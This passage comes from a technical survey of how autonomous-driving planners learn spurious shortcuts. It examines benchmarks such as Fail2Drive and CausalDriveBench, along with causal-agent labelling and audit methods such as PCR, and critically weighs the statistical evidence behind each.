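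Other shortcuts come from the expert's predictable habits. PDM-lite pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, and the training data contains only successful drives, so a car in that data that has started to turn out can always continue safely. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested whether the planner treats its own heading as a sign that the road is clear. They placed it behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic in the other lane, and rotated it step by step. In all four scenarios they tried, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the rotation reached about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

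They found a similar fault in a scenario where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The planner brakes in response to the unusual arrangement of parked cars, before the car moves. But in CARLA, the moment the car pulls out depends on the ego vehicle's speed, so early braking delays it. The planner then comes closer to the parked car than the expert ever did. In the scene they measured, the planner planned lower speeds as the distance shrank to 6 m, but below 6 m it planned to drive on at 36 km/h, into the car.

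The evidence for these findings varies:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Responds to cones in any position and ignores the sign | Three edits of one scene |
| Uses its own heading as a sign that the road is clear | Speeds at many headings in four scenarios |
| Drives on if a nearby parked car has not pulled out yet | Speeds at many distances in one scene |
| Cannot change lane more sharply when close to an obstacle | Three distances in one scene |
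| Plans to stop closer to a pedestrian if the speed limit is higher | Three speed limits in one scene |
| Returns to its lane too early and scrapes the obstacle | Three example crashes |
| Keeps driving after a crash | Three examples and a mention of numerous others |

These results don't come from a large sample of scenes, so they show that the planner can fail in these ways but not how often it does. The link to the expert's habits is also an inference from the training data. To test it, Gerstenecker and colleagues would have to train another planner on data from a more varied expert and repeat the edits.

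### 100 pairs of routes

The same three researchers then built a closed-loop benchmark around such edits. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) describes 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, averaging 219 m. Each pair consists of an ordinary CARLA situation and a version with one targeted change, such as a deer in place of a pedestrian. Both routes have the same location, road layout and traffic settings. The changes fall into 17 classes.

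They ran seven trained planners on every route with three random seeds. The table gives the share of routes that each planner completed successfully:

| Planner | Input | Original routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
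| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | List of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Expert (extended PDM-lite) | Full simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The average drop for the trained planners is 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on the original routes but lost the most, even though it needs no perception. Success also fell for newer planners, from 93.3% to 70.7% for TFv6 and from 95.0% to 75.0% for BridgeDrive, according to results collected in *BLUE* (2026).

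The expert serves as a control. Its overall score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell by only 1.7%, so nearly all the changed routes can be driven. This result doesn't show how well a rule-based planner handles unexpected scenarios, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new ones.

An expert's failure, however, does not prove that a route is impossible. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested the same expert with a vending machine reaching 0.49 to 0.68 m into the lane. The remaining gap was always at least 2.32 m and the car was 1.84 m wide, but the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs. HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36.

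### Adding objects that should not matter

Most of the 22.8% does not come from spurious reliance on irrelevant objects. *Fail2Drive* sorts its changes into four categories, and only the robustness category adds things that a planner should ignore. The table gives the average change in overall score for the four strongest planners, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0:

| Category | Example of a change | Correct response | Change in score |
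|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Construction site in the opposite lane | Drive on as before | −4% |
| Visual, braking | Animal in place of a pedestrian | Brake as before | −7% |
| Visual, steering | Unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | Steer around it as before | −34% |
| Behaviour | Road completely blocked | Stop and wait | −54% |

Five of the 17 classes test robustness. Four of them add a construction site to the right of the road, a construction site in the opposite lane, an obstacle that the car can pass without leaving its lane, or a crowd on the pavement. In the fifth, an advertisement or bus stop has a picture of a child or a red light on it. Crowds are a good test because CARLA's standard scenarios include pedestrians only when they affect how the car should drive, so a planner can learn to brake for any pedestrian.

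The results for each planner were as follows:

| Planner | Score with added objects | Change |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 | −2.2% |
| SimLingo | 86.8 | −5.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 | −13.7% |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 | +4.1% |
| UniAD | 66.3 | −4.7% |
| Orion | 66.0 | −8.4% |
| TCP | 42.8 | +3.6% |

Two planners scored about 4% higher with the added objects. These increases are probably due to chance, unless the objects made the planners drive more cautiously. If they are due to chance, losses of a similar size are weak evidence of a shortcut. Only PlanT 2.0's score fell by clearly more than that.

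The score can also miss a shortcut. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which tests another driving system on these routes, counts a route as a success even if the car drove too slowly or left its lane. If Gerstenecker and colleagues used the same rule, a planner could brake or swerve for no reason and still succeed, as long as it hit nothing. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower on the changed routes in this category. SimLingo slowed beside a construction site in the next lane and prepared to move over, but usually drove on. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its own lane. It also swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the mailbox's position, which resembled that of cones at a construction site.

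Some of the slowing may be reasonable caution, for example beside a crowd at the kerb, but swerving towards oncoming traffic to avoid a mailbox is harder to justify.

Bulat and colleagues varied the type of object and kept its position fixed. They placed 14 roadside objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about 8 m of free road beside them. Five trained planners and the expert passed 12 of the objects, including a mailbox, without contact in every run. But TFv6 stayed behind a vending machine in two of three runs, and did the same with a plastic chair.

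In another test, Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine and two waste bins into an open road in small steps. TFv6 would not pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when the objects reached furthest into the lane. A planner that judged the free space should pass more reliably when the objects leave more room. Bulat and colleagues suggest that TFv6 was reacting to the clutter itself.

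### Changes that call for a response

A shortcut can also make a planner miss an important object when the familiar cue is absent. *Fail2Drive* tested this by removing parts of construction sites while the sites still blocked the lane. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, which confirms in closed loop the single case described earlier. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56.

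Because SimLingo has no lidar, Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ overfitted to the pattern a construction site makes in lidar data. But the two planners also differ in their networks and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lidar. The results also come from few routes, with 100 pairs across 17 classes, or about six per class.

The behaviour category is weaker evidence of shortcuts. When a truck or hay bales block the whole road, the car has to stop and wait for 60 seconds. The matching original route has no obstacle, so the comparison combines an unfamiliar object with a manoeuvre that the planner never practised. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5% here. When a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a photograph of a road, the four strongest planners' scores fell from about 100 to 0.

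*RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a planner on situations that arose from its own driving, including the moments before an expert would have had to take over. The planner's success rate on the changed routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and it stopped at blocked roads even though its training included none. Training on a wider range of situations may therefore be enough to correct some of these failures.

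A planner can also score lower even when it recognises the relevant object. When snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%. It had recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

### How high can a planner score without seeing the traffic?

To test the benchmarks, Löwens and colleagues replaced a planner's live camera images with stored views from the training drives. The planner did almost as well on *NAVSIM* with stored views as with live cameras. They started with DrivoR, which condenses its camera images into 64 vectors, and stored the vectors from the training drives with the car's position and heading. At test time, the modified planner retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 m, each from a different drive, and compresses each view to eight vectors. It plans from these and the ego status.

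Most of the stored views come from drives several weeks before or after the test moment. They contain the road layout and some indication of how busy the place usually is, but not the vehicles that are there now. The table compares the scores for different inputs, with the driving score for *Bench2Drive*:

| Input | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, second version | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
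| Ego status and detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | not tested |
| Ego status and stored views | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Ego status and live cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

If the human driver is already braking for a red light when a *NAVSIM* test begins, the ego status includes the deceleration and the stored views show the crossing ahead, so the planner only has to keep braking for four seconds. The planner also drives more slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoids most collisions but makes less progress.

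Routes in *Bench2Drive* are longer, and each starts from a standstill, so the initial ego status provides no useful clues. With stored views, the planner completed only 21 of 220 routes. These include all five routes of a scenario in which a vehicle joins a highway, where the planner succeeded by always slowing down before the junction. This is a shortcut because the planner slows in response to the place, whether or not a vehicle is coming.

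Such habits help less when the traffic changes. RealEngine, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, has 21 tests that add road users to recorded scenes. On these tests, the planner scored 53.8 with cameras, 39.2 with ego status alone and 28.1 with stored views.

Löwens and colleagues retrained DrivoR to use stored views, so these results do not show that the ordinary, camera-based version ignores traffic. They also checked whether DrivoR had memorised the test locations. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data, its score there rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

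### Does a planner only continue its own motion?

In the copycat problem, a planner tends to repeat or extend its own past motion instead of responding to the scene. PlanT 2.0's use of its heading is a related fault, and it appeared even though Gerstenecker and colleagues had withheld the planner's speed. In early trials, they had found that including the speed did more harm through causal confusion than any good it did.

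Recorded drives are a poor test of whether a planner copies its past motion, because the recorded future usually continues that motion. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) therefore keeps the past and changes the destination. Its 3,888 scenes come from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, each with one second of past motion, and run in a closed-loop simulator. A search along the connected lanes found other goals that the car could have reached by turning, changing lane or driving straight on, each as far from the start as the original goal. This produced 9,096 tests. A planner that only extends its past motion can reach at most one of several goals that share the same past.

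MTR, a network trained by imitation to forecast six possible paths, reached the goal in 51% of the original tests but only 21% of the larger set. If the larger set includes all the original goals, MTR must have reached almost none of the new ones, because the original goals alone would account for about 1,980 successes, slightly more than the 1,870 in the whole set.

But we can't infer much about copying from this, because MTR chooses its most probable path without knowing the goal. A human driver who didn't know the destination would do no better. Zhou, Shi and Li call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also tested a version that follows whichever of the six paths ends nearest the goal. It succeeded in 31% of the larger set. Measuring the drop properly would also require this version's result on the original goals.

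The remaining failures could be due to copying, with MTR leaving a turn out of its six paths because it predicts that the car will continue as before. But a car approaching a junction at speed may also have too little room to make a turn that the search has just assigned to it. The search penalizes lane changes but does not account for speed, and no expert drove to the new goals to confirm that they can be reached.

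Zhou, Shi and Li then combined MTR with reinforcement learning, which rewards progress towards the goal. The combined planner reached 50% of the goals. It also collided in more tests (22%, compared with 16%) and left the road in more (27%, compared with 9%), so much of the change came from planners getting stuck less and crashing more.

A shortcut can also help a planner. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that planners in CARLA use the target points along their route to recover from steering errors. Removing this shortcut without giving the planner another way to recover might make it drive worse.

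### What does a pair of runs prove?

CARLA runs vary by chance, so if a planner drives differently in one run with an edit than in one run without it, the edit may not have caused the difference. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario five times with the same settings and random seed, the driving score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2. Researchers therefore have to run both versions repeatedly and compare the averages.

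The effect may also be indirect. Suppose a planner slows down beside a crowd on the pavement, reaches the next junction two seconds later as a result, and hits a car there. Without the crowd, the planner would have avoided the crash, but its mistake at the junction might have nothing to do with pedestrians. Comparing the paths it plans with and without the crowd, at the moment the crowd first appears, would separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

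Even a reliable, direct effect does not show which rule the planner has learned. At least three rules would explain why PlanT 2.0 swerves around a mailbox on the centre line, and two further edits would distinguish them:

| Possible rule | Mailbox moved onto the pavement | Large container in place of the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve for any static object | Swerves | Swerves |
| Swerve for any static object near the lane | Drives on | Swerves |
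| Swerve for small static objects near the lane | Drives on | Drives on |

Each edit rules out some explanations, but others always fit the results so far. For example, a rule might depend on the distance between two objects, and no edit of a single mailbox would reveal it.

Researchers also need to know how much a plan changes after an edit that should not affect it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of edit on 246 real images. One edit removed a pedestrian near the car's path, and the other made the original image look like night but kept the pedestrian visible. For all six planners tested, the lighting change moved the plan further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Without the lighting edit for comparison, researchers might have mistaken many of the smaller shifts for a response to the pedestrian.

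Researchers can look inside the network to find the rule the planner uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the planner's internal activity into separate features. An image editor adds or removes a pedestrian or stop sign, or changes a traffic light, and the researchers check which features respond. A feature that responds to a pedestrian may still have no influence on the plan, so they would also have to switch it off and see whether the car still brakes.

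## How are causal agents labelled in real recordings, and how reliable are the labels?

Nobody can re-run a recorded street scene without one of its agents, so causal labels for real driving depend on judgements about what the driver would have done if that agent had been absent. People can watch a recording and decide which agents mattered to the driver, or a language model can draft the labels for people to correct.

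### Five labellers for every scene

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark whose group deletions Rahimi and colleagues criticised, provided the first large set of causal-agent labels. It covers the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains traffic recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. Labellers watched 20-second segments and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that was causal to the recording vehicle at any time. The instructions define a causal agent as one whose presence "would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". That includes agents a driver would allow for because of what they are likely to do, so a pedestrian at the kerb can count. Labellers who were unsure had to mark the agent as causal.

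The benchmark deletes the agents that nobody marked, so the labelling had to be cautious. Marking a parked car that didn't affect the driver does little damage, because the car just stays in the scene. But if everyone overlooks a cyclist who made the driver slow down, deleting the cyclist changes the correct path and makes the test wrong. Five people therefore labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them marked it. All five agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% had only one vote.

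Adding labellers helps catch causal agents that individuals overlook, but not those that their shared instructions leave out. If each of the five labellers independently overlooked 30% of the causal agents, all five would miss only about 0.2% (0.3⁵). But the instructions did not require them to trace chains of causes. If the recording vehicle follows a queue of five cars, every labeller should mark only the car directly ahead, even though braking by the first car could eventually affect the recording vehicle.

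On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were labelled causal. The share would be about 10% without the agents that only one labeller marked. Accepting a single labeller's mark suits a deletion test, but it would make the labels a poor reference for auditing which agents a planner relies on. If one cautious labeller had marked a harmless car, the audit would count a planner's needless braking for that car as correct.

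### Deleting the other 87%

Roelofs and colleagues tested six versions of three forecasting models, which predict the recording vehicle's path for up to eight seconds. Each model offers six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. The table shows how much this error changed per scene, in either direction, when they deleted different agents:

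| Deleted agents | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m |
| All static agents | 0.089 m |
| Random non-causal agents, as many as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |

In most scenes, deleting the non-causal agents changed the error by no more than 0.1 m. In a small share of scenes, it changed by more than 1 m, sometimes by up to 8 m. In one example, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. In another, the model predicted needless slowing even though the road was emptier.

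Roelofs and colleagues report that deleting the non-causal agents changed the forecast error by 25–38% of its original value, counting increases and decreases alike. The average error rose by only 2–8%, because many forecasts improved. For one model, MultiPath++, the deletion reduced the error in 43% of scenes. The measure can also miss a shift in the forecast, because the error stays the same if a forecast moves from half a metre left of the true path to half a metre right of it.

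Deleting causal agents had almost three times the effect of deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so the models distinguish between them to some extent. Deleting all the non-causal agents had a larger effect, but this may be because it leaves a street emptier than most in the training data, rather than because of shortcuts like the mailbox. Roelofs and colleagues also found examples that suggest the models infer the course of the road from other vehicles, even though the models receive a map. A row of parked cars shows where the road runs even if none of them affects the driver.

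Roelofs and colleagues reduced this sensitivity in one model by randomly dropping static agents from its training scenes. The average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m, and the model's forecasts on unaltered scenes also improved.

### How missed causes distort the figures

Rahimi and colleagues object, among other things, that the labels leave out indirect causes. In the queue of five cars, the test deletes the first four and keeps the one directly ahead of the recording vehicle. Suppose the first car has just started to brake and the others have not yet reacted. A good model can use this to predict that the recording vehicle will soon slow down, so its forecast gets worse when the first car is deleted. The benchmark counts this as excessive sensitivity, even though using the first car was sensible, so the reported figure is too high. The deletion matters less once the car directly ahead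 is braking, because that car's movement stays in the input.

Their other objection, described earlier, is that deleting agents in groups can change the correct path. The benchmark still compares the new forecast with the recorded path, so the reported figures can overstate the robustness of a model that wrongly keeps its forecast and understate that of a model that rightly changes it.

The objection is weaker for obvious cases, such as two pedestrians who both block the road. Roelofs and colleagues chose human labellers partly because people can see that both pedestrians matter. Removing one pedestrian at a time would not show this, since the other would still block the road.

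The published figures also allow a rough check for joint effects. In a scene with 100 agents, the smaller deletion would remove about 13 non-causal agents and the larger one 87, which is 6.7 times as many. The average change was 2.6 times as large, about the square root of 6.7, which is what we would expect from many small, unrelated shifts. Strong joint effects would probably have increased the change more. But a few scenes could have large joint effects without raising the average much, and those scenes could account for part of the long tail.

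Later researchers have used the labels to test their own models. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, built a forecasting model that learns which agents are causal and filters out the rest. They report that it is up to 54% more robust to the removal of non-causal agents, with little loss of accuracy. But robustness means little unless the forecasts also respond to causal agents. In one of Roelofs and colleagues' comparisons, the Wayformer model's forecasts changed the least when non-causal agents were removed, but also when causal agents were.

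### A language model's draft, corrected by people

Chembu and colleagues used a language model to label recordings from nuScenes for their benchmark, *CausalDriveBench*. They took about four moments from each of 850 scenes and discarded those with no nearby agents or no visible explanation for the driving, which left 3,189. For each moment, Claude Opus 4.6 followed a set of decision trees to draft a causal graph. Its arrows run from objects to the ego vehicle and between objects, and each object is active, dormant or a distractor, as defined earlier. People then reviewed every graph and found that 46% needed at least one edit. The most informative counts are these:

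| Edit | Count |
|---|---|
| Remove an arrow to the ego vehicle | 2,054 |
| Demote an object to distractor | 1,739 |
| Remove an arrow between other objects | 1,446 |
| Add an arrow to the ego vehicle | 527 |
| Promote a distractor to a possible cause | 314 |
| Add an arrow between other objects | 107 |

Reviewers demoted objects more than five times as often as they promoted them, so most disagreements about causal status involved objects that the language model had labelled as causes and the reviewers had not. Many of the removed arrows disappeared automatically when a reviewer demoted an object. Chembu and colleagues state that 90% of the edits changed an object's causal status, but such changes make up less than 40% of the operations they list, so the 90% may refer to edited graphs instead.

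Fixed rules added another source of error. Before the review, a program relabelled every agent behind the ego vehicle as a distractor, which affected 1,483 scenes. This is usually reasonable, but a car approaching fast from behind in the next lane is a good reason not to change lane. In that case the distractor label is wrong unless the reviewer notices and corrects it.

Reviewers who start from a draft may also accept its plausible mistakes, so two annotators tested the labelling scheme by labelling 50 samples without seeing the drafts. Chembu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for distractors, 0.87 for active objects and 0.63 for dormant objects, whose labels depend on guesses about what a pedestrian or driver will do next.

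In a later audit, an annotator who had not reviewed the scenes answered 365 of the benchmark's 7,285 questions without seeing the graphs or the official answers. Three answers differed from the official ones, an error rate of 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.3–2.4%). This is strong evidence that the official answers are correct, but weaker evidence that the graphs are, because a question can have a clear answer even when other parts of the graph are doubtful, and some questions supply distances that an annotator would otherwise have to judge from the images.

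### Do correct answers go with better plans?

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models that can answer questions in words and three general vision-language models. The best, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Four of the driving models scored lower than guessing would, which is 45.8% because most questions are yes/no and the rest have four options.

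A model with no causal understanding should still match the guessing rate, so these low scores must have other explanations. The scoring program counted answers it could not parse as wrong, and some models seem biased toward one answer. When asked whether a conspicuous distractor explained the driving, the driving model Orion was right 94% of the time and SimLingo 14%. On yes/no questions about two causes acting together, Orion scored 12% and SimLingo 72%. A fixed bias toward "yes" or "no" could produce this reversal.

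On average, the driving models were also 6.8 percentage points less accurate on distractors than on active objects, which suggests that they tend to treat harmless objects as causes. The general models showed the opposite pattern.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error of the planned trajectories (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned closest to the recorded drives, with an average error of 0.68 m, but answered only 54.9% of the questions correctly. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Trajectory error is also a weak measure of causal understanding, since a small network without camera input can do well on nuScenes by extrapolating the vehicle's own motion.

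A more direct test is to tell a model that something in the scene is different, such as a red light in place of a green one, and see whether its plan changes. Orion's plan stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, and its plan clearly changed in the right direction in 48.7% of cases.

### Why the alternative trajectories are only references

To score the changed plans, Chembu and colleagues needed trajectories for scenes that never took place. Claude Opus 4.6 placed the altered agents, then chose the ego vehicle's positions at half-second steps, while a program checked each step for collisions, lane position and abrupt changes of speed. A final audit rejected 177 of 1,177 trajectories because the ego vehicle hit something or left the permitted road area.

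The remaining 1,000 are physically possible, but they may not be what the human driver would have done, so Chembu and colleagues call them references rather than ground truth. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when the light 30 m ahead turns red. One driver brakes gently at once, and another waits a second and brakes harder. Both stop at the line, but their positions differ by an average of 1.6 m over the next three seconds. The lowest average error of any model on questions of this kind was 1.97 m, so differences in driving style could account for a large part of it.

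The checks also limit braking to about 3 m/s², so the references cannot include an emergency stop, such as one for a child who runs into the road.

### Testing learned traffic simulators

A learned traffic simulator is a network trained on recordings to move all the road users in a scene. It could make re-runs more realistic than hand-written rules do, but only if its road users react to the right things. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Waymo labels by running each scene once with the simulator moving everyone and once with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded drive. In one scene, the replayed vehicle stops for a yellow light and the simulated car behind runs into it.

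In the TrafficBots V1.5 simulator, the replay changed the realism score by 0.025 on average for the agents that the standard test evaluates, and by 0.042, or 68% more, for the agents that the labellers had marked as causal. The next table compares three simulators on the standard agents. A scene counts as a failure if the replay lowers its score by more than 0.05, with or without the ego vehicle included in the score.

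| Simulator | Realism score | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a better realism score than TrafficBots but fails twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute the failures to training without any vehicles outside the simulator's control. SMART learned from recorded movements instead. TrafficBots' failure rate fell to 7.2% when the researchers made a random 10% of agents follow their recorded paths during training.

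The labels fit this test imperfectly because they show which agents influence the ego vehicle, while the test depends on which agents the ego vehicle influences. Schofield and colleagues argue that the two usually go together, but a car in front affects its follower much more than the follower affects it. Replaying the recorded drive is also a mild intervention, and it cannot show how others would react to a new manoeuvre. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, concludes that current learning methods cannot guarantee correct reactions in such cases. It suggests, among other things, collecting data with automated vehicles that deliberately probe how people respond.

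*CaFe* labels reactions in Waymo recordings without annotators. Its "ghost test" estimates what a car would have done if nobody else had been there, and uses this to identify the likely cause of a reaction. The resulting dataset covers 531,099 scenes and records who reacted to whom, which the human labels do not. But errors in the estimate of what the car would have done can produce wrong labels.

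The same work also measured how often secret instructions to one vehicle affect others in existing types of simulator. The instructions displaced 23–83% of nearby uninstructed vehicles, even when the instructed vehicle's motion did not change. A researcher using such a simulator to measure causal effects could mistake this effect for a reaction to visible traffic.

### Where each kind of label goes wrong

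| | Human labels (Waymo) | Corrected model drafts (nuScenes) | Constructed labels (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Any one of five labellers | A language model, fixed rules and a reviewer | The scene's recipe or a re-run |
| Typical mistake | A harmless agent counts as causal | A plausible but false cause survives the review | The assigned role does not fit the positions and speeds |
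| Indirect causes | The instructions leave them out | The graph can include them if the images show them | A re-run measures them if other agents can react |
| Joint causes | Labellers have to notice them | A rule keeps both of two independent causes | Single removals can miss them; group removals can find them |
| Possible check | Agreement between labellers | Blind labelling and question audits | Another run without the agent |
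| Driver | Real | Real | Scripted, and may react differently from a person |

Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong, as with the queue of cars, so agreement shows only that they are consistent. A researcher could measure their accuracy by having them label rendered simulator scenes where each agent's effect is already known from re-runs. Including queues, pairs of blocking cars and harmless traffic close to the ego vehicle would show which kinds of causal agent people miss and which kinds of harmless agent they label as causal.

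## Do results on synthetic scenes carry over to real driving?

PCR, the audit method that combines influence with geometry, found 89% of the planted shortcuts in SpurGen with few false alarms. That result justifies trusting PCR's flags on a real planner, whose shortcuts aren't known in advance, only if real shortcuts resemble the planted ones, the planner's detector describes the scene well enough, and an object's position and motion show whether it matters. Each of these conditions fails in some ordinary street scenes, and the one published test of PCR on a trained planner can't show how many of PCR's flags were right.

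### Three premises

In SpurGen, a shortcut always belongs to an object with its own entry in the planner's input. But Guo and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a planner that slows near a building facade. Their audit could not have flagged a facade in SparseDrive, the trained planner they examined, because PCR tests only the agents that the planner's detector reports. SparseDrive's detector learned the ten object classes of the nuScenes dataset, which include barriers and traffic cones but no buildings, billboards or mailboxes. If SparseDrive braked for mailboxes, the audit would miss it unless the detector misclassified a mailbox as one of those ten classes.

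The second premise matters because the geometric prior is multiplied by the detector's confidence. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector reports her with a confidence of 0.3. With a class weight of 1, her prior is only 0.3 even if she is in the middle of the lane. If the planner brakes for her more than for anything else, her normalised influence is 1 and her PCR score is 0.7, above the flagging threshold of 0.5. The audit would then flag her as an object to hide from the planner. SpurGen's noise test varied confidence at random, but in real images confidence tends to fall for objects that are small, dark or half hidden, including some that a driver most needs to notice.

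SpurGen hardly tests the third premise, because its shortcut objects stand beside the road and its hazards are in or near the lane. Real streets have harder cases, such as a car waiting in a side road. It is motionless and outside the ego vehicle's corridor, so its prior is zero, but a careful driver may still ease off the accelerator in case it pulls out.

### SparseDrive on 81 frames

SparseDrive plans from six camera images. Its planning stage uses the 50 highest-confidence detections and outputs six future positions. Guo and colleagues zeroed the features of one detected agent at a time, reran the planning stage and measured the relative change in the plan. They did this for 4,016 agents in 81 frames from nuScenes. An agent counted as causal if its prior was at least 0.6 and as spurious if it was below 0.2.

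| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average influence of a causal agent | 0.046 |
| Average influence of a spurious agent | 0.005 |
| Ratio of the two | 9.5 |
| Most influential spurious agent in each frame, on average | 0.048 |
| Open-loop error, nothing masked | 0.89 m |
| Open-loop error, PCR's flags masked | 0.96 m |
| Open-loop error, influence method's flags masked | 0.99 m |

If the change is relative to the length of the plan, an influence of 0.048 could mean that a 30 m plan ends about 1.4 m short. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive responds mostly to the agents that matter, but in some frames relies on an irrelevant agent as heavily as on a causal one.

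The ratio of 9.5 is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion, that SparseDrive responds far more to agents in or near its path than to the rest. The prior does not depend on the planner's output, so the ratio could have come out close to 1. But the ratio does not show that the remaining responses are mistakes, because these frames have no relevance labels. Any response to an agent that is irrelevant under the prior counts as spurious, even if it is sensible, such as slowing for the car in the side road.

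The sample is also small. Each nuScenes recording lasts 20 seconds and has two annotated frames per second, so 81 frames amount to about two recordings. Only 64 of the 4,016 agents counted as causal.

The second half of the conclusion compares a maximum with an average. There were 3,151 spurious agents, or about 39 per frame, and the largest of 39 values will be well above their mean even in a planner without shortcuts. As a rough guide, suppose the influences followed an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. With a mean of 0.005, the largest of 39 would average

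0.005 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/39) ≈ 0.021

The measured value of 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few low-prior agents probably have an unusual influence. But chance alone could account for a good part of the figure, and so could slow driving. If the ego vehicle is moving so slowly that its plan covers only 2 m, a shift of 10 cm is a relative change of 0.05.

PCR's flags have a related problem, because some agent in every frame has a normalised influence of 1, however small its effect. The 81 frames contained only 64 causal agents, so at least 17 frames had none, and in those frames PCR may have flagged agents that barely moved the plan. The average of 1.63 flags per frame is therefore weak evidence of how many shortcuts SparseDrive has.

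Guo and colleagues found that the flagged agents had a higher average influence (0.056) than the causal ones (0.041), which they call a direct sign of causal confusion. However, PCR selects agents partly for their high influence, and the most influential members of one group will usually score higher than the average member of another.

### Why did masking make the plans slightly worse?

Masking what PCR flagged raised the open-loop error by 0.07 m. Guo and colleagues take this small change as proof that open-loop error does not reflect what a planner relies on. The ego-status experiments make that interpretation plausible, and removing a shortcut that works on recorded drives should raise the error a little.

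Two less favourable explanations fit equally well. Some of the flagged agents may have mattered, and hiding them harmed the plan. Or the zeros used to mask them may have disturbed the network, which had probably never received such input in training. Masking the same number of randomly chosen low-prior agents would help test the second explanation. The collision rate also rose, from 0% to 0.08%, but there were so few frames that the increase probably reflects a single planned position.

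In SpurGen, masking lengthened one plan by 12.9 m, while SparseDrive's plans stayed close to the originals. If SparseDrive has shortcuts that PCR can find, they are probably weak. The most relevant synthetic result would then be PCR's F1 of 0.61 on the mock planner with weak shortcuts, not the 0.92 on the default one.

### Simulated causes and real pedestrians

There is better evidence that causal labels from simulation can help to train a model for real data. Rahimi and colleagues at EPFL trained the forecasting model AutoBots on two tasks at once. In the first, it forecast the paths of real pedestrians in the ETH-UCY recordings. In the second, it had to order the neighbours in simulated crowds by the true effect of removing them. The quantity that training minimised was

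forecast error on real scenes + α · ranking error on simulated scenes

where α sets the weight of the second task. The real recordings had no causal labels. The table gives the average forecast error in metres when AutoBots trained on different shares of the real data:

| Training | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Plus simulated scenes, no causal labels | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
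| Plus labels for causal and non-causal neighbours | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Plus ranking by size of effect | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

With ranking, AutoBots trained on a quarter of the real data matched its earlier performance on all of it. The improvement was 4–5% in each column. With the full real data, part of the improvement came from simulated scenes without causal labels, which alone lowered the error by 0.010 m out of a total reduction of 0.023 m. With a quarter of the data, these scenes alone did not help, so the gain depended on the ranking task.

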